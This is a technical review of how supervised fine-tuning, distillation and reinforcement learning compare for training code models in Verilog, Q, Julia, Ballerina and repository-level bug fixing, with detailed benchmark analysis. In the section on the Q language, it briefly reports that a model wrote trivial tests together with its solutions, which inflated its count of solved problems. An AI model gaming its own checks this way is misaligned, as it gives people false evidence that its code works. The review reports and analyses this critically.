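2. The simulator feeds the same random inputs to both designs. A combinational circuit gets 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. A sequential circuit gets 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles, each starting with a proper reset.
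3. For sequential circuits, the simulator repeats the runs with resets arriving at random. If there are several reset signals, it tries every combination that doesn't conflict.
4. The checker compares the outputs every time the clock signal changes, which adds up to 200,000 comparisons for a typical sequential circuit.

A design earns a reward of 1 if every output matches and the answer follows the required format, and 0 otherwise. Very long answers also lose some reward. The checker runs 32 simulations in parallel and tests 15 designs per second, so checking the 2,048 rollouts of one training step takes a little over two minutes.

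If a rollout contains the counter above with `q == 10` in place of `q == 9`, the counter's output matches the reference design's for nine clock cycles after a reset. On the tenth, the reference returns to 0 but the faulty counter goes to 10, so the reward is 0.

The method can miss errors, though. A 500-cycle run is too short to show whether a counter restarts after 1,000 cycles, so the checker would accept one that never restarts. Random inputs also rarely produce special cases. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a comparator that always answers "not equal" would almost certainly pass 100,000 random tests.

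### How often the checker is wrong

To measure false negatives, Zhu and colleagues compared each reference with itself. Their checker rejected 0.3% of these identical pairs. They attributed these errors to problems with the simulator and the randomisation. Testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, rejected 7.6%.

The false-negative rate in training is probably above 0.3%, because comparing a design with itself is the easiest case. A correct rollout can differ from the reference wherever the description leaves a choice open, such as what the circuit outputs before its first reset, and the checker may reject it.

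The test for false positives used subtle faults that DeepSeek-V3 inserted into sequential reference designs. The checker caught 65% of the faults, while testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3 caught 40%. A 65% detection rate seems low for a reward, because if half of all rollouts were correct and the checker accepted 35% of the wrong ones, about a quarter of the rewarded designs would be wrong.

The real figure is probably lower. Some of the inserted faults may not have changed the circuit's behaviour, leaving nothing to catch, and a 7-billion-parameter model makes plenty of obvious mistakes. The benchmarks also have their own tests, so a model that had only learned to fool this checker shouldn't have scored higher on them.

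### CodeV-R1 before and after RL

To get training data, Zhu and colleagues collected about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from GitHub and had DeepSeek-V3 write a description of each. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote its reasoning and a new design from each description. After removing problems that two Qwen coding models could already solve, designs that Yosys couldn't turn into a circuit, and answers too similar to the benchmarks, they had 87,000 examples. They then distilled DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with six passes of SFT on these examples.

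The RL stage used only 3,100 problems. A problem was included only if DeepSeek-R1's design matched the GitHub original in simulation and the SFT model failed at least once in five attempts. The matching requirement removes bad references. For example, one GitHub file contained an empty module and some comments, from which DeepSeek-V3 wrote a description of a 32-bit divider. If that pair had reached the RL stage, a working divider would have failed to match the empty reference.

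If one model describes a piece of code and another turns the description back into equivalent code, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the description is correct. The designs would also match if the first model described every adder as a multiplier and the second built an adder whenever it was given a description of a multiplier. Zhu and colleagues prove that a match guarantees a correct description, but only under an assumption that rules out such paired errors.

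The SFT examples didn't have to pass the matching test. RL therefore had cleaner data than SFT as well as a different objective, and the scores can't separate the two effects. These are the pass@1 scores, with DeepSeek-R1's own for comparison:

| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After RL | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval-Machine (descriptions by software) | 60.2 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 81.0 |
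| VerilogEval-Human (descriptions by people) | 31.9 | 65.7 | 69.9 | 81.5 |
| VerilogEval v2, design from a description | 31.3 | 65.2 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 32.2 | 57.4 | 72.9 | 64.8 |
| RTLLM v2 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 68.0 | 64.7 |

SFT adds more than RL on every benchmark. RL adds 15.5 points on RTLLM v1.1 but only 0.3 on VerilogEval-Machine. RTLLM v2 has 50 designs, so the gain of 10.8 points on it amounts to about five designs. There was also only one training run.

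According to the paper's main text, the SFT model answered the test problems at a sampling temperature of 0.6 and the RL model at 1.0, but an appendix gives 1.0 for testing in general. If the temperatures did differ, the difference probably didn't give RL an advantage, since more random sampling usually lowers pass@1. Still, a careful comparison would test both models at several temperatures and report each model's best score.

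The RTLLM results are the best evidence here that RL achieved something that additional SFT might not have. The 7-billion-parameter model beat its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, by 8.1 points on v1.1 and 3.3 points on v2, whereas a model that only imitates its teacher usually does slightly worse than the teacher. But a student fine-tuned only on the DeepSeek-R1 answers that matched the original designs might also have beaten the teacher's average, because it would have imitated the teacher at its best. There was plenty of computing time to try this, since the RL stage took about 2,030 GPU-hours, more than three times the 624 that SFT took.

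On VerilogEval, where the student is still well behind its teacher, much of RL's gain came from the student writing more code that compiled. Across the two kinds of task in VerilogEval v2, RL reduced the number of programs that didn't compile from 332 to 173, and the number that compiled but failed from 1,825 to 1,725. Compile errors therefore account for 159 of the 259 failures that RL removed.

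Zhu and colleagues suggest several reasons for RL's much larger gain on RTLLM:

- **Similar problems.** A measure of textual similarity puts the RL problems much closer to RTLLM than to VerilogEval.
- **Longer designs.** An RTLLM v2 design has about 400 tokens on average, compared with about 120 in VerilogEval v2. Longer designs may leave more room for RL to help.
- **No tables or graphs.** About 29% of VerilogEval v2 problems give the specification as a table or graph. The RL model solved 55% of these and DeepSeek-R1 solved 78%. RTLLM has no such problems.

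The last reason explains most of the remaining gap between the student and its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on VerilogEval v2. The scores imply that the student solved about 74% of the problems without tables or graphs, and DeepSeek-R1 about 77%. The student had probably seen too few tables in training, and RL on other kinds of problems didn't make up for that.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their data filtering by running RL on two other sets of problems. One had 16,000 and included easier problems. The other had 14,000 and used DeepSeek-R1's designs as references without checking them against the originals. The model's answers grew longer with the filtered problems but shortened for part of the run when easier problems were included. The training reward stayed clearly lower throughout with the unchecked references than with the filtered problems.

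They conclude that both filters improve RL training, but they give no benchmark scores for the models from the other two runs. Longer answers aren't necessarily better. When some of the references are wrong, correct designs for those problems score 0, so a lower reward is expected and doesn't show how much the model learned from the rest. The filters are sensible, but this experiment doesn't show that they made the final model better.

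### SFT usually adds more

In *VeriReason*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report scores for four models after each training stage. They started from an existing dataset of 26,500 Verilog problems, used GPT-4.1 to check the answers and add reasoning, and generated a testbench with at least 100 test cases for each problem. They then kept 1,892 problems on which a base model's eight attempts earned varied rewards, excluding those where nearly all the attempts were bad or nearly all were perfect.

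Their GRPO reward is 2 for a design that passes the testbench and 0 for one that doesn't parse. A design that parses but fails earns between 0.1 and 1.1, depending on how closely its structure resembles the reference. This makes groups with identical rewards less common, but the RL stage still rewards imitation, since a failing design can earn more than half the full reward by resembling the reference.

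These are the pass@1 scores on the two parts of VerilogEval:

| Model | Machine: before | After SFT | After GRPO | Human: before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.6 | 38.6 | 44.7 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.4 | 51.9 | 55.9 | 21.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 23.9 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 26.1 | 41.1 | 51.3 | 18.8 | 23.2 | 27.5 |

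GRPO helped in all eight cases, by 5.4 points on average. SFT added 10.7 points on average, and it helped more than GRPO in seven of the eight cases. GRPO helped more only for the 3-billion-parameter model on VerilogEval-Machine, by half a point. On VerilogEval-Human, the two stages helped CodeLlama about equally. The consistency across cases is more convincing than any single difference, since 2 points on the Human problems is only about three designs out of 156.

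*VeriReason* also says in its introduction that GRPO gives substantial gains with as few as 20 annotated examples. That would matter a great deal for languages with little data, but the paper's experiments don't support it, since none of them varies the number of training problems or uses a set of 20.

*ChipMATE* (2026), by Yu, Lin and colleagues, shows a similar split on newer models. They used the 87,000 examples from CodeV-R1 for SFT on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. For RL, they kept only the problems that the SFT model solved some of the time. Their reward is 0 for code that doesn't compile and rises in small steps for code that runs and has the right ports. The remaining 0.8 depends on the share of outputs that match.

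On VerilogEval v2, SFT raised pass@1 by 19.2 points for the smaller model and 22.0 for the larger one. The RL stages each added 1.4 to 6.5 points. As with CodeV-R1, the temperature was 0.6 for the SFT models and 1.0 for the RL models.

In one of these RL stages, Yu and colleagues trained two language models to work together, one for each of two engineering roles. In chip companies, one engineer often writes the Verilog while another independently writes a model of the same circuit in a language such as Python, and they investigate any differences between the two versions. The language models also write their versions separately. A simulator compares the outputs, and each language model can then revise its own code without seeing the other's.

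The effect of this arrangement depended on which revisions the models accepted. Pass@1 fell by 11.6 to 14.3 points when they accepted every revision, but was 4.3 to 4.4 points higher than the Verilog model working alone when they kept only revisions that brought the two versions closer together. Without a partner, the trained Verilog models scored 67.4% and 75.3%, so the final scores of 75.0% and 80.1% depend partly on extra attempts at test time.

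The Python role also needed new SFT examples, because hardly anyone publishes Python models of Verilog circuits. DeepSeek-R1 translated only 17% of the CodeV-R1 designs correctly on the first attempt and 35% with a second try. This took more than 200 hours and $2,000, and produced about 25,000 examples. Yu and colleagues then wrote a program that translates Verilog into Python by fixed rules, which produced another 36,000 in under two hours at no cost. A language model added written reasoning afterwards. With both sets and some extra examples of difficult circuits, SFT and a separate RL stage raised the 4-billion-parameter Python model's score on VerilogEval v2 from 46.8% to 77.6%. When people have written few examples in a language, a program can sometimes supply correct ones by translating them from another language.

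### When SFT makes the model worse

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RTLSeek*, found the opposite pattern, with SFT lowering the score and RL producing the whole gain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three stages:

1. SFT on 5,167 pairs of descriptions and Verilog modules from public sources, only some of them verified.
2. GRPO on 3,570 descriptions that had no tests. The model wrote several modules in each reply, and the reward counted those that parsed and had different structures from one another.
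3. GRPO on 829 problems with testbenches, using a reward that also counted the structurally different modules that passed.

The table shows the results on RTLLM v1.1 with some of the stages left out. The third column gives the share of all modules that were correct. The last gives the share of problems for which one reply contained at least one correct module.

| Training | Modules per reply | Correct modules | Problems solved in one reply |
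|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1.15 | 15% | 23% |
| SFT, then RL without tests | 4.14 | 15% | 32% |
| SFT, then RL with tests | 2.42 | 28% | 45% |
| All three stages | 3.22 | 40% | 76% |
| All three, but no reward for variety | 1.70 | 35% | 55% |

Before any training, the model solved 32% of problems when it could write several modules per reply and 27% when it could write only one. SFT alone lowered the solve rate to 23%, a small drop on a benchmark of a few dozen designs. With five replies per problem, the drop was larger, from around 50% to 31%.

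The most likely reason is the quality of the SFT examples. CodeV-R1 and ChipMATE used 87,000 examples with written reasoning from a strong model, while RTLSeek used about one-seventeenth as many, written in the style of the people who had published the code. This fits the head-to-head experiments, in which SFT on other people's answers also transferred poorly. RTLSeek also trained only a small set of added weights and used a different starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of example quality.

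RL without tests more than tripled the number of modules per reply, but the share of correct modules stayed at 15%. Only the stage with a simulator raised that share. Rewarding variety seems to have been useful preparation, since the simulator stage did much better after it than directly after SFT.

RTLSeek's 76% isn't comparable with other models' pass@1 scores, though. A reply with three different modules has about three chances to be correct, so the score is closer to an ordinary pass@3. The 40% share of correct modules better reflects how reliable each design is. Zhang and colleagues place their 76% beside the 73% of CodeV-R1, which had only one chance per reply, and this makes RTLSeek look stronger than it is.

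### A language that models can read but not write

All these models could write some Verilog before training, but the models in *Technical Report* (2025) started with almost no ability to write Q, a terse language that financial firms use to analyse price data. A team from the bank Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect adapted Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to the language. The team produced Q versions of 678 LeetCode programming problems that had Python solutions, and used 542 for training and 136 for testing.

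The pass@1 scores before training show what the models lacked:

| Model | Description to Q | Python to Q | Q to Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 6.6% | 0.7% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.2% | 30.9% | 90.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter model could translate most Q programs into working Python, but it could almost never translate Python solutions into working Q. So its difficulty was writing valid Q rather than understanding the algorithms.

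The team made the SFT examples with a form of rejection sampling. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model each problem with its Python solution and had it write up to eight Q versions. They ran these, kept the ones with correct outputs, and fine-tuned the model after every 20 new solutions so it could solve more problems in the next round. At first, the model wrote the tests together with the solutions, and the number of "solved" problems rose quickly because the model had learned to write trivial tests. The team then had it write tests and solutions separately, and checked the final set by hand.

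Even then the loop stalled when the remaining problems were too hard. Progress resumed only after the team trained the model on about 1.5 million tokens of ordinary Q code and documentation. RFT and RL can stall in the same way, because both depend on the model producing some correct solutions.

Every model then went through further pre-training on Q text, SFT on the solved problems, and finally GRPO. The finished 32-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 59%, about 30 points above Claude Opus 4. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 39%, and the 7-billion-parameter model about 31%.

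The Q text alone did little, raising the number of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved from none to between 4 and 9 out of 136. SFT produced the first large gains. GRPO then improved every model except the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, whose pass rates typically fell. The two largest models improved most.

The team also varied the length of SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model, which gives a rare hint about whether more SFT could replace RL. These are the shares of test problems solved:

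| SFT steps | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 38.2% | 44.9% | 41.2% | 46.3% | 41.9% | 41.9% | 33.8% | 33.8% |

These figures are probably higher than pass@1 would be, given the finished model's 31%. The model did best after just under two passes through the 4,336 training examples, at eight per step. By four passes, it was solving 17 fewer problems, so repeating the same examples wouldn't have replaced the RL stage here. A larger set of examples might have, but the team had already used every problem its pipeline could solve.

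The team cautions that high scores on this benchmark don't make a model good at everyday Q. LeetCode problems lead to Q that looks like Python, whereas people mostly use the language for short database queries. The team found informally that the models often gave better general answers about Q before SFT and RL than after. SFT gave a higher benchmark score when it started from the original Qwen model (46.3%) than from the one trained on real Q code (37.5%).

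### Julia and Ballerina

Samaraweera and colleagues tried to overcome the shortage of examples without using a stronger model. They worked with Qwen3-8B on Julia and on Ballerina, a language for connecting online services that barely appears in pre-training data. The model writes a program, and software compiles and runs it. If the program fails, the software returns either the error message or one failed test, and the model tries again. Programs that eventually pass become SFT examples. This is meant to confine the retries to data collection, so that the finished model can answer in one attempt.

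The next step is GRPO on problems chosen by difficulty rating. The reward uses the tests from Agnostics, a method by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues for running RL in any programming language. Agnostics checks only what a program prints for a given input, so the same tests work for Julia, Ballerina or Python. A new language needs only a way to compile and run its programs.

The reward includes partial credit for compiling and for each test passed. Samaraweera and colleagues skip any group in which no program earns the full reward, so that partial credit doesn't favour programs that pass only a few easy tests. This also means the model again learns nothing from problems it never solves.

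They measured the results on MultiPL-E, which translates standard Python benchmarks into other languages, and on a version of LiveCodeBench from Agnostics. These are the total gains in pass@1 over the starting model:

| Language | MultiPL-E | LiveCodeBench (Agnostics version) |
|---|---|---|
| Julia | +24.6 | +30.2 |
| Ballerina | +45.3 | +22.1 |

On MultiPL-E, the Ballerina score rose from about 4% to 49.7% without human-written training examples. For Julia, SFT alone roughly matched the best earlier results, and the full method beat them by up to 7.6 points on MultiPL-E and 14.2 on LiveCodeBench. If SFT exactly matched those results, it supplied about 17 points of the 24.6-point gain on MultiPL-E and about half of the 30.2-point gain on LiveCodeBench. RL would then have contributed more on LiveCodeBench, the harder benchmark. The full method cost about a sixth as much as the earlier method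 and used a quarter or a third of the data (the paper gives both fractions).

Their example of a successful retry suggests that a model can fail in an unfamiliar language for a trivial reason. The model's first Julia program for adding up the digits of a number failed all four tests, and Samaraweera and colleagues blame negative numbers and differences between Julia and Python. But the program looks correct for 123 and 0, two of the four tests shown with the corrected version. Its function is called `sum_digits`, while those tests call `sum_of_digits`. If the tests were the same both times, the wrong name alone would explain all four failures.

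### When syntax has to come first

Samaraweera and colleagues argue that RL can't start from the base model in such languages because nearly every program has a syntax error, so almost no rollout earns a reward. They report that training was stable only with the SFT stage. A simple calculation supports their argument. If one program in a thousand passes, only 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts contain the success they need to be informative. Even with 64 rollouts per group, only about 6% do.

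The 7-billion-parameter Q model solved none of the 136 test problems, whether it had one attempt or four. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 6.6% in both cases, so it was probably solving the same nine problems each time. GRPO could learn hardly more from those results than from a score of zero, because the attempts in almost every group would be all correct or all wrong.

In Verilog, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved about a third of the RTLLM problems before any special training, and 48% within five attempts (pass@5). A GRPO run on that model would therefore have had informative groups from the start. That leaves speed and quality as the reasons to do SFT first, and the missing control, RL without SFT, would be well worth running.

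The starting model also matters, because skill at reasoning doesn't help RL if the model can't express its answer in the target language. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model, which learned mostly from mathematics and ordinary software, scored 0.0% on RTLLM when Zhu and colleagues tested it, even with five attempts per problem. A general Qwen coding model of the same size scored 32.2%.

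A developer can find out which situation applies, with little compute, by sampling eight or sixteen programs for each of a few hundred training problems. If hardly any compile, the model needs SFT first, and the Ballerina results suggest that training on its own corrected programs can be enough. If many problems have both passes and failures, RL can start at once. For models between these two cases, partial credit for compiling might replace some of the SFT, though none of these projects tested that. SFT also doesn't guarantee that RL will work afterwards, and it didn't for the smallest Q model.

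## Distillation from stronger models and reports of large training runs

CodeV-R1 learned most of its Verilog by imitating DeepSeek-R1. For Python and other popular languages, anyone training a small model can usually find a stronger one to imitate. RL is then worth the extra compute only if it works better than training on the stronger model's answers, or improves a model already trained on them.

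### One model, trained two ways

DeepSeek ran an early comparison on Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter model. It trained one copy with GRPO for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, and another with SFT for two or three passes over 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1. These are the pass@1 scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, where GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

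| Training | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 40.2 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Distillation only | 57.2 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

The distilled copy of the model scored 17 points higher on code than the copy trained with RL. The gap was not due to too few RL attempts. At 512 rollouts per step, the RL copy generated more than 5 million answers of up to 32,768 tokens each. The distilled copy trained on at most 2.4 million answers, counting repeats, all written beforehand by another model.

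DeepSeek concluded that small models trained with RL alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't compare supervised fine-tuning with RL in general. The teacher has 671 billion parameters and was itself trained with RL, so the distilled model learned from the results of RL on a model about 20 times its size. DeepSeek also didn't include distillation followed by RL, though it expected that RL could improve the distilled models substantially.

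DeepSeek's scores for the large model at each stage of training show how well SFT can pass on what RL has taught. These are the LiveCodeBench scores by difficulty:

| Stage | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a few thousand examples | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| First RL stage | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| SFT on selected answers, starting again from the base model | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| Second RL stage | 83.5 | 34.4 |

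In the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on a new set of examples, including answers selected by rejection sampling after the first RL stage. The resulting model matched the RL model on medium problems and did slightly better on hard ones. SFT on good answers from an RL-trained model can therefore give a base model most of the benefit of RL.

### Feedback on every token

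In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and the teacher calculates the probabilities it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like RL, this trains the student on its own attempts, but the student gets feedback at every token instead of one score at the end, and the code doesn't have to be run.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with RL on mathematics and code problems. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's written answers:

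| Further training | LiveCodeBench v5 | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 55.0 | – |
| RL | 52.9 | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 60.3 | 74.4 | 1,800 |

This test is better controlled than DeepSeek's because both methods started from the same distilled model. RL raised its code score by 10.9 points. On-policy distillation raised it by 18.3 points with a tenth of the compute, or 1,800 GPU-hours, although that figure can't include the compute used to train the teacher.

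A later result shows a much smaller gap between distillation and reinforcement learning. *SCOPE* (2026) combines a teacher's corrections with extra reinforcement of correct answers the student was unsure about. On HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces problems, its average relative improvement was 4.69% over on-policy distillation and 4.21% over GRPO, so GRPO was ahead of on-policy distillation by only about half a percent. The advantage of distillation presumably depends on how much better the teacher is than the student, so the large gap in Qwen's results may not carry over to other pairs of models.

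Test results can also help when a teacher is available. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* that moving towards the teacher's choice of token doesn't always make the student's answer more likely to be correct. They weight each token's feedback by its predicted effect on the student's reward, and sometimes reverse it. Their method did better than ordinary on-policy distillation on both mathematics and code.

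### RL after two million examples

Two papers from the chip company NVIDIA examine RL after heavy distillation, the combination missing from DeepSeek's experiment. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) applied RL to DeepSeek's own distilled models. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) then built a stronger distilled model in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and trained it with the same RL method and problems.

For the SFT stage, Liu and colleagues collected 247,000 mathematics prompts and 136,000 code prompts, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of increasing size, from 36,000 answers to 2.2 million. Scores rose with both the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt. The number of prompts seemed to matter more, though that estimate comes from only seven datasets. Scores kept improving up to the fifth or sixth pass through the data.

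This may explain why SFT on another model's answers works so well here but transferred so poorly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. That experiment repeated the same 64 problems hundreds of times, while Liu and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of thousands of different problems and made only a few passes over them.

The table compares both 7-billion-parameter models before and after RL. LiveCodeBench v5 here covers problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and v6 covers problems from February to April 2025.

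| Distilled model | v5 before RL | v5 after RL | v6 before RL | v6 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's | 37.6 | 51.8 | 34.1 | 44.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' | 48.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 | 52.1 |

RL added more than 8 points even after SFT on 2.2 million examples. SFT had already levelled off, so more passes over the same examples probably couldn't have produced this gain, though new or better-chosen examples might have produced part of it. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-7B, trained only with SFT, scored 51.3 on v5 and 46.1 on v6, above Liu and colleagues' SFT model but well below their RL model.

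The better SFT model was still better after RL. Its lead over DeepSeek's model shrank from 11.2 points to 5.4 on v5, but only from 9.7 to 8.0 on v6. Liu and colleagues emphasise a proportionally larger narrowing between two of their own SFT models, from 6.6 points to 1.6, but that was on AIME 2024, after RL on mathematics problems alone. On code, RL may not make up for weak SFT.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from running tests. The RL stage began with mathematics problems, moved to code, and finished with more mathematics. Liu and colleagues also report that a version trained only on mathematics reached 53.5 on v5 and 48.0 on v6, so about half of the improvement in code was possible without running any programs.

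Answers also grew longer during the main mathematics stages, as the length limit rose from about 8,000 tokens to 24,000. Longer answers give the model more room to reason and check its work, but they also use more compute on each problem, so some of the improvement may come from the extra compute at test time.

Liu and colleagues ran mathematics RL before code RL because they found code RL more stable in that order. They attribute this to code tests, which produce more false positives and false negatives than answer checking in mathematics. The first AceReason paper also reported that code RL reached higher LiveCodeBench scores when it started from a model already trained on mathematics.

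### Fixing bugs in real projects

Contest problems need only a short, self-contained program. In repository-level programming, the model gets a bug report or feature request (an *issue*) and the project's codebase, and responds with a *patch*, a set of edits to the existing files. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub.

The project's own tests can supply the reward. The patch should make the tests that failed because of the bug pass, without breaking any that already passed. The model usually works as an *agent*, reading files, running commands and revising its edits over dozens of turns. The record of these steps is called a *trajectory*, and SFT trains a model to imitate such trajectories.

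Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, published both SFT and RL results for two models. They had two strong open-weight models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempt thousands of issues. They discarded failed attempts, very long ones, and issues that the teachers always or never solved. This left about 12,600 trajectories for five passes of SFT. For RL, they used a version of GRPO on similar issues, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified issues solved:

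| Model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8 | 61.4 |

The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.2%. That test used different agent software, but SFT clearly accounts for most of the improvement. After RL, the small model solved 29 more issues and the large one solved 18 more. These gains are probably larger than chance would produce, since *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that repeated tests of a different model on this benchmark varied by about 1 point.

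Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish on time. Early in RL, about 20% of rollouts ran out of turns, tokens or time before submitting a patch, often because the model kept writing and revising its own tests. These rollouts all scored 0, even the 24.3% that contained a correct fix. About 5% of all rollouts were therefore correct but unrewarded, and training eventually collapsed.

Song and colleagues solved this by automatically submitting the unfinished patch and giving it half the normal reward if it passed. They also told the model after every turn how many turns it had left. Both changes were sensible, but they make it harder to tell whether RL taught the model to fix more difficult bugs or to stop once it had a fix.

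Two projects that started from Qwen3-32B show the same pattern as DeepSeek's comparison. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists DeepSWE, which used only RL, at 42.2% and SWE-Lego, which used only SFT, at 52.6%. The projects used different training data and agent software, so the results support the general pattern but don't measure the gap precisely.

Project tests also have gaps. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that researchers often collect tests from GitHub or have a model write them, without checking them rigorously. RL with its learned reward model scored 3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than RL with test results alone. DeepSeek had earlier used a reward model for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for a similar reason.

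### Rewarding resemblance to the real fix

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a model without running the projects' code. This avoided installing the right versions of the many packages that an old project's tests need, which can take a lot of work. They collected proposed changes from 4.6 million GitHub repositories and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the relevant files, then wrote a patch. A badly formatted answer scored −1. Any other answer scored between 0 and 1, depending on how similar its text was to the patch that the project's developers had accepted.

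The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. In the earlier example of adding up odd numbers, the loop with the wrong starting position would score about 0.99, because only one of its 148 characters is wrong. The correct one-liner couldn't score above 0.66, because it is only half as long as the loop. SWE-RL therefore has a similar weakness to SFT on reference solutions, even though it uses GRPO. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage different but equally good fixes.

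It worked anyway. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B for 1,600 steps and compared it with an SFT version of the same model. The SFT examples included reasoning and edits that the original Llama model had written for the same set of GitHub changes, filtered using the real patches, as well as general coding and conversation data. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues each model fixed when told which files to edit:

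| Model | Correct format | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| SFT | 96.2 | 29.6 |
| RL | 95.6 | 34.8 |

RL fixed 26 more issues than SFT, and formatting doesn't explain the difference. An unfamiliar teacher's style doesn't explain it either, because the SFT examples came from the same model. Comparing and reweighting fresh attempts with GRPO seems to have helped even when the reward was crude.

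Wei and colleagues needed to give partial credit. When they rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still near zero at the end of training, because developers can write the same fix in many ways.

The RL model also did better than the SFT model on tasks unrelated to fixing bugs, though some of those differences are misleading. On a mathematics benchmark that required a particular answer format, the RL model scored 73.7% and the SFT model 54.0%. When the scoring software also accepted another common format, the SFT model's score rose to 71.7%, which narrowed the gap to 2 points. On an extended version of HumanEval, the RL model scored 79.9% and the SFT model 73.2%, a difference of about 11 problems.

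Wei and colleagues' main result, 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, came from writing 500 patches per issue and using generated tests to choose among them. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%. Neither score is directly comparable with Song and colleagues' 61.4%, which was measured with one attempt per issue.

### What a rollout costs

RL's need for fresh rollouts makes it expensive. DeepSeek's published costs, which assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, show the scale for a very large model:

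| Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero, which had no SFT | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

These figures don't give separate costs for SFT and RL within R1's training, but they show why distillation looks so cheap to other developers. They can download R1's answers, or generate new ones, without repeating the RL that made those answers good.

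Repository-level RL also requires the infrastructure to run entire software projects. Song and colleagues needed about 13,000 Docker images, which are packaged copies of a project and everything it needs to run, spread over many machines. Each training step had 128 rollouts of up to 150 turns and 90 minutes each, for a combined running time of at most 192 hours. Some environments failed to start, and Song and colleagues excluded those rollouts so that the model wouldn't be penalised for hardware faults.

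For distillation, a teacher also has to solve the issues in the same environments. Song and colleagues started with about 27,700 issues and had the teachers attempt each one between 3 and 12 times, for a total of at least 83,000 attempts, as many as in 650 steps of their RL. Unlike RL, SFT can reuse the successful attempts, and other developers can reuse them too. The SFT tests in *Priming Base Models* used about 430,000 trajectories covering software engineering and other agent tasks. A single open-weight model, GLM-5.2, generated most of them.

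Cost also limits which experiments researchers can run. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) used distillation for 32-billion-parameter models because RL was too expensive at that size, and used RL only for 1.5-billion-parameter models. Many published comparisons of RL and distillation therefore involve small models, which benefit most from a teacher. In DeepSeek's early trials with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, pure RL produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and DeepSeek saw large gains only from 32 billion parameters upwards. It also argued that surpassing the best existing models may still require larger-scale RL, since distillation needs a better model to copy.

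### Separating the causes

These reports are strong evidence that RL can still improve models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters after extensive SFT, but much weaker evidence for why it does. In Liu and colleagues' pipeline, the model got new problems, longer answers, more compute and a different objective at the same time. Song and colleagues kept the type of problem the same but changed the time limits and the information the model received after each turn. Neither team ran a control that used the same compute to train on more teacher answers.

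A finished model's score may also not show how each training stage affected it. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.4 on LiveCodeBench v5 after RL on reasoning problems. The score fell to 67.2 when the developers taught the model to switch between long reasoning and quick answers, and to 65.7 after RL on general tasks. They accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. Their table starts after the reasoning stage, so it doesn't show how much that stage added. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is more useful here because it reports results after SFT and after separate RL stages for mathematics, contest code and repository-level work.

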